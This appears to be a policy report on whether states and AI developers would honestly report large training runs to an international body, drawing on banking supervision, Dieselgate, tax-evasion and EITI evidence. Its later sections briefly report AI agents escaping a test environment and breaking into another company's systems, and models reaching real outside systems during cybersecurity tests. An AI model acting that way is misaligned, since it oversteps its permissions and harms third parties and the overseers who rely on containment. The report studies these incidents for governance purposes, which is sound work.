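### What a government gains from candour

A government may fear that a domestic run is unsafe, since its own citizens could be among the first people harmed. But it can usually stop the run under domestic law without telling anyone abroad, so it gains from reporting mainly if it wants outside expertise or wants to blame an international rule for an unpopular decision.

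Reciprocity probably matters more. A government that files honestly can demand the same from its rivals, and information about their runs may be worth more to it than keeping its own runs secret. This incentive depends on the rivals being able to tell whether its filings are honest. If they can't, the government can collect their honest filings and still send false ones.

Whether a government gains by hiding a training run depends partly on the chance of exposure. Let B be the value to the government of hiding the run, q the chance that someone later exposes it, and C the harm to the government if that happens. Considering only these factors, the government does better to hide the run when B is greater than qC. If q is 0.4, the illustrative figure used earlier for an outside source, C must be more than two and a half times B for disclosure to be the better choice. If q is 0.1, C must be more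 than ten times B.

A government that can plausibly claim ignorance faces a lower C, because other countries will punish a careless ministry less than a dishonest one. A government that expects to shield its developers therefore has a reason to keep its monitoring weak. Making governments responsible for every hidden run in their jurisdiction would remove this excuse, but it would also punish governments that did not know about the runs.

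Rivalry between agencies makes it harder for a government to conceal a false filing. An energy regulator, a customs service, an intelligence agency and an AI safety institute may each hold part of the evidence about a training run. The false filing stays hidden only if all of them keep quiet, and one of them may gain influence or budget by exposing another's failure. This protection disappears if a single ministry both collects the evidence and promotes the industry.

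### Overstating a company's activity

A government may also overstate the activity of a company it dislikes, such as a foreign-owned developer or one whose managers have criticised the government. It might do this to provoke an inspection or justify new restrictions at home.

If the figures for the spring run were reversed, with the developer truthfully filing 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the government falsely filing 3.4 × 10²⁶, the body would see what looks like underreporting by the developer. The rule of believing the higher figure, which works when both parties want the total to look small, would lead the body to accept the false filing. The chips' maximum speed limits how much the government could exaggerate, but still leaves plenty of room. The developer's best defence would be its own records, which it may be reluctant to open.

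### State and federal bank examiners

Regulators' leniency towards local firms can be measured when two authorities judge the same firm. American banking is an unusually good example. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a timetable that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how federal and state examiners rated the same bank under the same rules.

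Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Across 45,102 observations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners' scores were on average 0.095 points worse than state examiners'. This is equivalent to federal examiners scoring a bank one point worse in about one examination in ten and agreeing with state examiners in the rest. The gap is small on a five-point scale, but scores rarely change, and the gap equals about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's score over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades.

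The true gap may be larger, because some banks adjusted their books in the six months before a federal visit, which would have improved their federal scores. The rotation also covered only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the average does not show how state examiners treat banks already in serious trouble.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at where the gap was wider. Each row of the table shows the approximate effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

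| Difference between states or banks | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | 50% |
| Larger bank | 30% |
| Fewer state examiners later hired by financial firms | 25% |
| Weaker growth in local house prices | 20% |
| Less of the state budget spent on training examiners | 10% |

The results for unemployment and house prices suggest that state supervisors were lenient with banks to protect the local economy, which resembles shielding. Agarwal and colleagues also treat a later job in finance as a sign of an examiner's skill. Their finding on later jobs, together with the statistically weak result on training, suggests that some supervisors were less able to spot problems. Both ignorance and motive therefore seem to have played a part, with local unemployment having the largest effect.

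Corruption did not explain the gap, which was no wider in states where courts had convicted more officials of corruption. If examiners had been lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, more of them should have moved into finance in the lenient states, but fewer did. A government could similarly protect its AI developers without anyone taking a bribe, because its officials sincerely want the industry to do well.

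The leniency probably did harm. A bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", one with a score of 4 or 5, if its past federal scores exceeded its state scores by an extra standard deviation. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results on these harms do not prove cause and effect, but they think lenient supervisors probably delayed corrective action.

### National and European bank supervisors

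The euro area is a closer test for an international agreement, because its governments moved supervision of their largest banks to a body above the state. In November 2014, the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 banks, mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets, while smaller banks stayed with national supervisors. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studies German banks from both groups that had lent to the same company.

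These banks used their own models to calculate a risk weight for each loan, which determines how much capital they must hold against it. Supervisors approved and monitored the models. Before the change, larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did on loans to the same company, even though their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the change, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and the difference disappeared.

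The national supervisor had accepted flattering figures from its biggest banks. A ministry could similarly accept a low total from its biggest AI developer, and it would be hard to tell whether the ministry was trusting or complicit. Haselmann and colleagues found no similar favour for banks with heavy losses, so size seems to have mattered more than financial distress in their study. In the American study, both bank size and local distress widened the gap. A leading AI developer would be large, and its government might see it as essential to the economy.

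The European supervisor was fairer but less well informed, apparently because it was more distant from the banks. Under its supervision, large banks' models became worse at predicting which of their safer borrowers would default. An international body for AI may face the same trade-off, which is a reason to want a state filing even from a somewhat biased government.

### Volkswagen and the German approval authority

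The Volkswagen emissions case involves Germany's vehicle approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), and one of the country's most important companies. A carmaker needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a model in the European Union, and that approval is valid in every member state. In 2015 it became public that Volkswagen had installed software that made its diesel cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the software was in 11 million vehicles, 8.5 million of them in Europe, and that American authorities discovered it.

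In October 2016, a European Parliament committee of inquiry questioned the KBA and other national authorities for more than ten hours and came away unconvinced, according to Agence Europe's *National authorities fail to convince MEPs in VW scandal*. The committee's final report, as summarised by the news site L24, concluded that member states and the European Commission had known for more than a decade that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Yet national authorities had carried out only the standard tests, and none had searched for cheating software.

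All three explanations for a wrong state filing have some support here. The European Parliament's summary of the inquiry noted that expertise, staff and money could vary substantially between authorities, which fits ignorance. The authorities also depended on the carmakers they were meant to check. The summary criticised their reliance on tests in the carmakers' own laboratories and the conflicts of interest that could arise when carmakers hired the testing firms.

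Deliberate silence is harder to prove. In Transport & Environment's *The true scandal of Dieselgate is regulatory capture, T&E says*, the group's clean vehicles director accused national regulators of ignoring glaring evidence to protect their carmakers or their own business. The parliamentary inquiry's findings support a narrower claim, that regulators knew about a suspicious gap and did not investigate it. Since the gap affected most diesel cars, they may have blamed a poor test rather than suspecting fraud. Even after the inquiry's hearings, outsiders could not easily tell whether regulators had protected Volkswagen or had just lacked curiosity.

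The phrase "their own business" suggests that authorities also wanted to keep their customers. A carmaker could choose among the authorities of 28 member states, so a strict authority risked losing customers to a lenient one. Countries that compete to host data centres could be similarly tempted to be lenient, even with foreign developers, where national loyalty is not a motive.

The EU responded by giving the Commission powers of its own. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission could review the work of national authorities, test vehicles, suspend or withdraw approvals and impose penalties. Tests of cars already on the road also became mandatory. The auditors did not assess whether these changes had solved the problem. The new powers are still much stronger than a second filing, because the Commission can test cars without relying on what the carmaker or the national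 authority reports.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The gap in American bank ratings was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Whether a training run took place is a matter of fact, so an official who leaves out a known run is lying, which takes more nerve than giving a bank a generous score. Leniency towards AI developers may therefore show up mainly in questions with room for argument, such as whether two stages of training count as one run above the threshold. Omission of known runs could be rarer than the banking evidence would suggest.

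Other differences suggest that a government would be more likely to shield an AI developer than a state supervisor would be to shield a bank. The banks in the American study were small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and no state supervisor thought that its banks would decide a contest with a hostile power. Federal examiners could also visit the banks and read the same loan files. An international body might not have such access, in which case a government would run less risk in shielding a developer.

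Volkswagen sold its cars in the United States, where another government could test them. A foreign government cannot examine an AI training run this way. It can test a released model, but that gives only a rough estimate of how much computation went into it, and companies never release some models. The kind of outside discovery that exposed Volkswagen is therefore less likely for AI unless the body has inspectors, chip records or whistleblowers.

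### What the events of late 2026 show

The models of shielding predict the worst outcomes when a developer and its government want the same thing. In the United States, the two often disagree in public. For instance, leading developers have requested international oversight, and the Trump administration has rejected it. A December 2026 dispute about cryptography shows the relationship in more detail.

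On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team coordinating closely with it to do any further work, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, so exactly what the agency asked for remains uncertain.

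The companies gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timeline.

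If the reports of a request are right, the government and the companies disagreed about whether the research should continue. They still cooperated on what to tell outsiders. VandeHei says the private conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. This is discouraging for dual-channel reporting, which requires at least one party to be willing to tell the international body. Public quarrels over policy are therefore weak evidence that a developer would report what its government wanted to hide.

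The secrecy had a good reason, since publishing the weaknesses would have helped attackers. It was also temporary. On 2 December the government publicly warned organisations to change their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. A government can evidently become more open when silence would leave its own systems and citizens exposed. A hidden training run might not create the same pressure, because foreign rivals would benefit most from learning about it.

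The US government learned of the discoveries from the companies, as a ministry that depends on developers' forms would. But VandeHei also says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, in something like a secret regulatory regime. If this is accurate, the government may know more about domestic AI development than its published rules suggest. However, an administration that hides its oversight from its own public is unlikely to include the results in a filing for foreigners.

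A government also sometimes gives differing accounts of the same facts. On 2 December, a notice signed only by the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Different offices may have been writing for different audiences, so an inconsistency in a state filing is not necessarily a sign of shielding.

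### Where shielding is most likely

A government is most likely to shield a developer when it owns the developer or is its main customer, and when it believes it is in a close military race. A dominant national company, a weak economy and a filing prepared by the ministry that promotes the industry would all add to the risk. So would a lack of outside evidence, because a government has little to fear from a false filing that nobody can check.

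By these criteria, the United States and China are among the most likely to shield their developers, and an agreement would depend on them most. An American company has some room to contradict its government by reporting honestly on a commercial run, but much less on classified work. A Chinese company would probably find it harder to send figures its government disputed to a foreign body. Countries without leading developers have less to hide, though some may be lenient to attract data centres.

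Careful studies of American and European banking provide fairly good evidence that supervisors favour firms close to home. The evidence that a government would knowingly omit a training run is much weaker, and it gives no basis for estimating how often this would happen. A treaty's designers should expect at least some leniency in doubtful cases. It would be prudent to assume that a government will leave runs with military value out of its filing unless it expects someone else to reveal them.

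## Why would a developer underreport, and would a second filing deter it?

A lenient government does little harm if its developers report honestly. Their honesty depends on what they gain by omitting or understating a run, how likely they are to be caught, and the consequences if they are. A second filing mainly affects the chance of detection.

### What a developer gains

The simplest motive for underreporting is to appear to stay below the reporting threshold. In the invented case, the developer must report a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 0.9 × 10²⁶. A false figure gains the developer very little if crossing the threshold only means filling in a form, but the gain could be very large if it means safety tests, inspections or, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a ban.

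A developer can also avoid the reporting duty honestly by training a smaller model, which may be what the people who set the threshold wanted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. One imperfection is that a filing just below the threshold looks the same whether the developer trained a smaller model or underreported a larger run.

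Developers also want to hide their plans and costs from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish. A filing on a training run would consist largely of such information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran into the same concern when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

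But Anthropic did show this evidence to the evaluators, who told readers which kinds they could not discuss. A company can therefore keep trade secrets from the public and still report honestly in private, if it trusts whoever receives the report. It might well trust an American nonprofit more than an international body that rival governments help run, so the motive to underreport to protect secrets would probably be stronger under a treaty than it is today.

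Honest reporting may hurt developers most by delaying their runs. A large cluster costs a lot even when it is idle, and a rival may release a comparable model in the meantime. Developers have much less reason to hide runs if the body acknowledges a filing within a day than if they must wait two months for permission.

Developers may underreport because some information is embarrassing. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss reports on the models that developers use inside their own companies, often for AI research. They expect developers to be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards, or models that work with little human supervision. Confidential reports limit the damage to a company's reputation, but a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish could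 discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A government may avoid monitoring its developers for a similar reason.

### Lies, favourable readings and mistakes

A developer that knowingly omits a run above the threshold, or files a total it knows is too low, is lying. A more common problem will probably be a developer that picks whichever reading of an ambiguous rule suits it, for instance on whether two stages of training count as one run.

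A recent case in California shows how much a developer can legally leave unreported. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

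The breach became public anyway, but the only outside investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Informed people can also disagree about whether a developer has crossed a line. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considered the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, so the dispute seems to have been about interpretation.

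A second filing exposes a developer's favourable reading of an unclear rule only if the government reads the rule differently. If the ministry has accepted the developer's reading, much as German supervisors accepted flattering figures from their largest banks, the two filings will match. A heavy penalty for breaking an unclear rule is also hard to justify. Clearer definitions would probably help more here than a second filing.

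Developers also leave things out by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

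In this case, preparing evidence for an outsider was enough to reveal the omission. A second filing might similarly help honest but careless developers catch omissions, since they would have more reason to check their totals if they knew a ministry was also counting.

### Are the incentives to mislead weak?

Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports on internal models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce risks, including risks from internal use. Regulators could use this written record if a company's safety claims later turned out to be false or incomplete. However, Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may find the reports hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody else can check.

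That concession weakens the argument considerably, because a written record makes a lie more damaging to the developer once someone discovers it but does little to help anyone discover it. The argument is more convincing for the rules Charnock and colleagues had in mind than for a treaty. An unflattering report on internal models may bring unwelcome attention, whereas an honest filing under a treaty that limits training could stop the run.

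Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer some evidence, though mixed, of how candidly a leading developer writes about itself. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. These findings are compatible, since a company can describe its evidence fairly and still conclude too much from it.

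In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving those examples out therefore made the public account more flattering than the full one, even without any false statement.

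The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as a sign of candour because it revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. This assumes that Anthropic left out nothing worse. Jurkovic and colleagues could not have checked this, since they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should make omissions easier to notice.

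All these reviews concern one company, which chose to let outsiders review it. Across the industry, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" in 2025. None of the reviews tested whether a developer would truthfully report the size of a training run that a treaty prohibited. The reviews are some evidence that developers rarely need to lie under today's rules, but very little evidence about whether they would need to under stricter ones.

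### When honest reporting pays

Economic models of tax evasion usually treat a false report as a gamble, and the same approach works for a hidden training run. Let D be, as before, the chance that the two filings disagree because the government reports a run that the developer omitted. Let q be the chance that the disagreement ends in a formal finding against the developer. This is narrower than the q in the government's calculation, which covered any kind of exposure. Let F be the developer's loss if there is a finding, and G its gain from hiding the run. Considering only these factors, honest reporting pays when

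D × q × F > G

Suppose the developer in the invented case is deciding whether to hide the July run. Reporting it would lead to a safety review that delayed the model by 30 days, and each day is worth $2 million, so G is $60 million. If D is 0.30, q is 0.20 and F is $400 million, the expected loss from hiding the run is $24 million, which is less than G, so the developer does better to hide it. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time. All of these values are illustrative.

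| Change | D | q | F | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | $400 million | $24 million |
| The government never shields | 0.60 | 0.20 | $400 million | $48 million |
| The government never shields and knows about every run | 1.00 | 0.20 | $400 million | $80 million |
| Four in five discrepancies lead to a finding | 0.30 | 0.80 | $400 million | $96 million |
| The penalty triples | 0.30 | 0.20 | $1.2 billion | $72 million |

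Doubling any one of D, q or F has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them. The most important term is therefore the one that can rise by the largest factor. In this example that is q, which could rise fivefold, while D could only slightly more than triple. The body also has more control over q, because it can investigate discrepancies quickly and insist on seeing records, but it cannot make a government look for hidden runs or report them.

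F has no upper limit in principle, but the penalties in current law are low. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A single fine of that size would not deter a developer with $60 million to gain, even if detection and punishment were certain. Most of F would have to come from other consequences, such as a halt to the developer's training or the loss of customers. Very high penalties may also lower q, because a government will fight harder to prevent a finding that could ruin its country's leading AI company.

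Reducing G also works. If the safety review took ten days instead of thirty, G would be $20 million, and the original expected loss of $24 million would deter the developer. A faster review may be easier to negotiate than a much larger penalty.

The second filing adds less deterrence when the body already has other evidence. With the outside source from the earlier model, the chance of exposure is 0.40 without the state filing and 0.58 with it. At the same q and F, the expected loss rises from $32 million to about $46 million. The state filing would change the decisions only of developers whose gain fell between those two amounts, because those with less to gain would already report honestly and those with more to gain would still hide the run.

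### Evidence from tax returns

Tax authorities often compare a taxpayer's own report with someone else's report of the same income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly selected people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

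The audits found that evasion was close to zero for income that third parties, such as employers and banks, also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier version of the paper put the two rates at about 0.3% and 37%. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported, presumably because there was so little evasion to deter.

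The Danish result is the best evidence that a second report can deter false ones. For wages in Denmark, D and q are both close to one, since the authority will notice a gap between the two reports and can collect the tax. But the second report there comes from an employer, who usually has little to gain from hiding an employee's salary, while a government may have a lot to gain from hiding a training run.

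Ecuador is a better guide to what happens when enforcement is weak. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined companies' income tax returns there. The tax authority could estimate a company's revenue from its customers' purchase records, credit card sales, customs data and bank records, but had barely used this information before 2011. On 24% of returns for 2009 and 2010, companies declared less revenue than the third parties had reported.

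In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies whose returns showed such a gap, asking them to file corrected ones. The returns covered past years, so companies could change what they reported but not what they had earned. Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's returns before and after the notice, and checked that companies without a notice rarely amended theirs.

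Only 11% to 19% of the companies filed an amendment, depending on the year of the return. Some emails never arrived, but most companies just didn't respond, and those with larger gaps were no more likely to respond. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive. In the formula, D was one for these companies because the authority had already found the discrepancy, but q was low, so most could safely ignore the notice.

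Among companies that raised their reported revenue, the size of the increase depended on what the authority had told them. The notices for 2009 and 2010 gave the third-party figure, and these companies added 93 cents of revenue for every dollar of the gap. More than a third of all amended returns matched the figure exactly. The notices for 2008 mentioned a gap but didn't give the figure, and companies added only 36 cents per dollar, with 6% of amended returns matching. So if an international body shows a developer the government's total and the developer corrects its filing to match, the agreement is weak evidence that the total is right.

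Ecuador taxes profit, however, and the companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Their taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of the original gap. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", a category the authority could not check without a full audit. If the companies that amended their returns had matched the third-party revenue and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax. The notices brought in about $2 million.

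Honest mistakes probably do not explain this pattern. More than a quarter of the companies that received notices had originally reported no revenue, and the new costs followed the new revenue very closely. Carrillo and colleagues could not rule out every other explanation, but concluded that at least some of the added costs were probably fake.

Carrillo and colleagues also found that in 26% of returns, companies stated lower costs than third parties had reported, even though higher costs would normally reduce their tax. Some of these companies owed no tax anyway, but 5% of returns from companies that did owe tax also understated costs. They suggest that companies understate both revenue and costs to look small while keeping a plausible profit rate. An AI developer could similarly scale down several fields of its filing together to stay below a reporting threshold.

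The comparison with AI has limits. Half of the Ecuadorian returns reported annual revenue of about $41,000 or less, and the tax authority had tens of thousands of companies to watch. An international body would deal with far fewer developers and could follow up every discrepancy. The Ecuadorian companies filed their original returns when the authority rarely checked them against other records. Under a treaty, developers would know about the checks before they filed, which should deter some false filings that a later notice could only prompt them to correct.

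### Where misreporting could move

In Ecuador, the authority had good evidence about revenue, so companies adjusted the costs they reported. Just as profit is revenue minus costs, the computing time spent on training is roughly a cluster's total computing time minus the time spent on everything else, such as answering users' questions. A government can estimate the total from its own records, but it has much less evidence of how the developer divides it.

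In the invented case, state records might confirm the cluster's total chip-days almost exactly without showing how many the hidden July run used. A second filing could therefore make developers more honest about hardware but leave the amount of training as uncertain as before. The table gives a rough judgement for each part of a filing.

| Field | What a government could learn without the developer | Risk that misreporting moves here |
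|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and power supply | Most of it | Low |
| Number and type of chips | A good deal, if sellers keep records | Low to moderate |
| Start and end dates | When the cluster was busy, but not what it was doing | Moderate |
| Total FLOP | An upper limit | High |
| Training data | Almost nothing | High |
| Expected capability | Little before release, more from tests afterwards | High before release |
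| Monitoring, security and testing plans | Little, unless it inspects the developer or takes part in the tests | High |

Total FLOP is the most worrying field because it determines whether a run exceeds the threshold. The chip-use registers that Scher and Thiergart describe would help if inspectors could verify them. Otherwise they would be another report from the developer, who could misreport chip use too.

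Governments could also change what triggers the duty to report. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments might allow companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. They also cite research showing that a tax on turnover, though less efficient, can be preferable when companies can easily invent costs. An equivalent rule for AI would require a filing for every cluster above a certain size, regardless of use, or count computing time as training unless the owner can show otherwise. Either rule would mean more could be checked against the second filing. It would also cover cloud companies that run large clusters without training models, and they would have to reveal a good deal about their business to prove that they weren't training models.

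## What happened when companies and governments reported the same payments?

Danish and Ecuadorian tax officials compared taxpayers' returns with reports from employers, customers and banks. In oil and mining, the second report comes from the government, so these industries are a closer precedent for an AI agreement. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), oil, gas and mining companies report what they paid a government, and the government reports what it received. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the two. By early 2020, EITI reports covered 422 fiscal years in more than 50 countries and $2.6 trillion of revenue, according to the foreword to Ravat's *Bridging the gap* (2020).

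The campaign that led to EITI wanted reports from companies alone. In 1999 Global Witness described how oil money had freed a small elite in Angola from accountability to the country's citizens. The Publish What You Pay coalition then pressed for stock exchange and accounting rules that would force companies to disclose their payments. According to Shaxson (2009), *Nigeria’s Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, that plan would have missed much of the money that passes through state oil companies, and companies feared losing business to less scrupulous competitors. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, launched EITI in 2002 as a voluntary scheme that included governments, and many companies that had rejected the campaign's plan embraced it.

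### One reporting cycle

UK EITI's *Approach and methodology* (2019) describes how Britain compared payments made in 2018. A multi-stakeholder group of government, company and civil-society representatives first decided which payments to cover. It included profit taxes, licence fees, an industry levy and pipeline charges, among others. It left out payments to the Coal Authority because they had become too small to matter.

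The group also decided which payments were material, meaning large enough to report. A company had to report a type of payment if its net total for the year reached £86,000. Companies that paid the oil regulator more than £1 million also took part, even if their other payments fell below £86,000.

Reporting forms then went to 51 oil and gas companies and 21 mining and quarrying companies. Most had taken part the year before, but government agencies had found ten of the oil and gas companies in their own records. Some companies dropped out because their payments were too small, and one mining company declined to take part, which it could do because the British scheme is voluntary. Companies that take part must waive their right to tax confidentiality before the administrator can see the government's figures.

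A senior official at each company approved its form. The group relied on the government's normal accounting rules for the agencies' figures. The administrator compared the two sets of figures and contacted both sides to find the cause of any difference above 1% or £10,000, whichever was lower. The tolerance was therefore £2,000 on a payment of £200,000 and £10,000, or 0.02%, on a payment of £50 million. Only the companies reported payments to local planning authorities, because no central record of these payments exists.

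Other countries set different thresholds for which companies to compare and which differences to investigate. Nigeria's 2021 report covered 69 companies but compared figures for only 22 of them, which had made 95.65% of the payments, according to *Key Highlights of 2021 Oil & Gas Industry Report* (2024) by NEITI, the Nigerian branch of EITI. EITI reported that unresolved differences of $77 million in an earlier Nigerian audit were well below the level at which the country had agreed to investigate further.

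Goldwyn (2008), in *Drilling Down*, a guide for campaigners, explains what should happen when the company's and government's figures for a payment still don't match. The company that says it paid should have the money traced through the banking system to identify the account that received it. The administrator's job normally ends once it has made a good-faith effort to resolve the difference and confirmed that each side's figure reflects that side's records. A regulator then has to settle the difference.

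### Why a match is not an audit

If an oil company owes $10 million in royalties but pays only $8 million, the company and the government can both report $8 million, and the figures will match. To find the missing $2 million, someone would have to check how much oil the company produced, the oil's price and the contract terms. Goldwyn, who advised Nigeria on its early audits, calls this kind of check "EITI Plus" because the basic scheme doesn't require it.

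Shaxson thought that much of the oil industry's mischief involved companies' costs, which the basic comparison of payments and receipts ignores. A company that pays $30,000 on paper for a pipe worth $10,000 reduces its taxable profit by $20,000, but its tax payment still matches the government's receipt. Companies in Ecuador seem to have done something similar when they added costs to offset the revenue the authority had found.

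In 2018, EITI's board commissioned a review of the comparisons. The resulting *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports* (Ravat, 2019) examined 30 country reports and found an almost universal belief that administrators vouched for the figures, though almost all of the administrators had explicitly written that they did not. Administrators normally rely on the companies' own auditors, and this can give little assurance. The accountants who examined Nigeria's figures for 2005 asked for confirmation that auditors had checked the companies' accounts to international standards. Only one auditor replied, about one company, according to NEITI's *Report on the Financial Audit 2005* (2008).

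Two matching filings on a training run would likewise not show that the developer had permission for it.

### Nigeria

Nigeria's first audit, for 1999 to 2004, went well beyond the basic scheme by also examining oil production and the work of government agencies. An interim report in April 2006 found that companies reported paying $232 million more than the central bank reported receiving. President Olusegun Obasanjo asked the accountants to keep working, and the gap fell to $16 million, about 0.02% of the $95.5 billion transferred.

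Goldwyn reports that the accountants resolved all but 11 of 365 differences. Officials had often recorded the wrong payer or the wrong type of payment, and some companies had reported sums by the date they were due instead of the date they were paid. In the royalty figures for 2003, Continental reported paying $45 million, but the central bank recorded only $11 million from it. Consolidated Oil reported $5 million, and the bank recorded $36 million. The two gaps almost cancel out, so the bank had probably credited some of Continental's payments to Consolidated Oil.

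The tiny final gap surprised people who knew how corrupt the industry was. Bright Okogu, the director of Nigeria's budget office, told Shaxson that the gap was small because buyers of the state's oil paid into a New York bank account that the state oil company could not spend from, which left reliable evidence of the payments. Another interviewee alleged that companies and agencies had colluded and "use the same set of books", but Shaxson could not establish whether this was true. Goldwyn answered the doubters by comparing such checks to a doctor listening to a patient's heart at every check-up, who usually finds nothing but may one day find a murmur.

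The same Nigerian audit found serious problems that the comparison could not have revealed. Data on the physical flow of oil were very unreliable, at a time when thieves were taking an estimated 100,000 to 500,000 barrels a day. The tax authority had let companies assess their own tax without checking their assessments. Foreign oil companies mostly completed their forms without resistance, while the state oil company and the oil regulator resisted completing theirs even when the accountants sat down to help them.

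The headline figure for the 2005 audit, which NEITI published in August 2009, was far larger. EITI reported more than $800 million of unresolved differences between what companies said they had paid and what the government said it had received, but most of that sum was not a mismatch between two filings.

| Part of the 2005 gap | Amount | What the two sides reported |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and royalties | $560 million | Companies had paid less than they owed |
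| Signature bonuses (fees for winning a licence) | $90 million | Companies reported paying more than the central bank recorded |
| Dividends, interest and loan repayments from a gas company | $207 million | The gas company reported paying, and neither the state oil company nor the central bank confirmed it |

The last two amounts come from a draft of the audit. They total $297 million, which is probably the source of the "around US$300m" that EITI gave for such payments. So the $90 million is the only clear conflict between two figures in the table. The draft also describes a gap in the opposite direction, where the central bank recorded $156 million more in taxes and similar payments than companies reported, about 1% of the total. The accountants thought signature bonuses might explain part of this gap but had not confirmed it.

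An even larger dispute was between two parts of the state. The audit estimated that the state oil company owed the government $4.7 billion for crude oil, but the company claimed that the government owed it $1.7 billion in subsidies.

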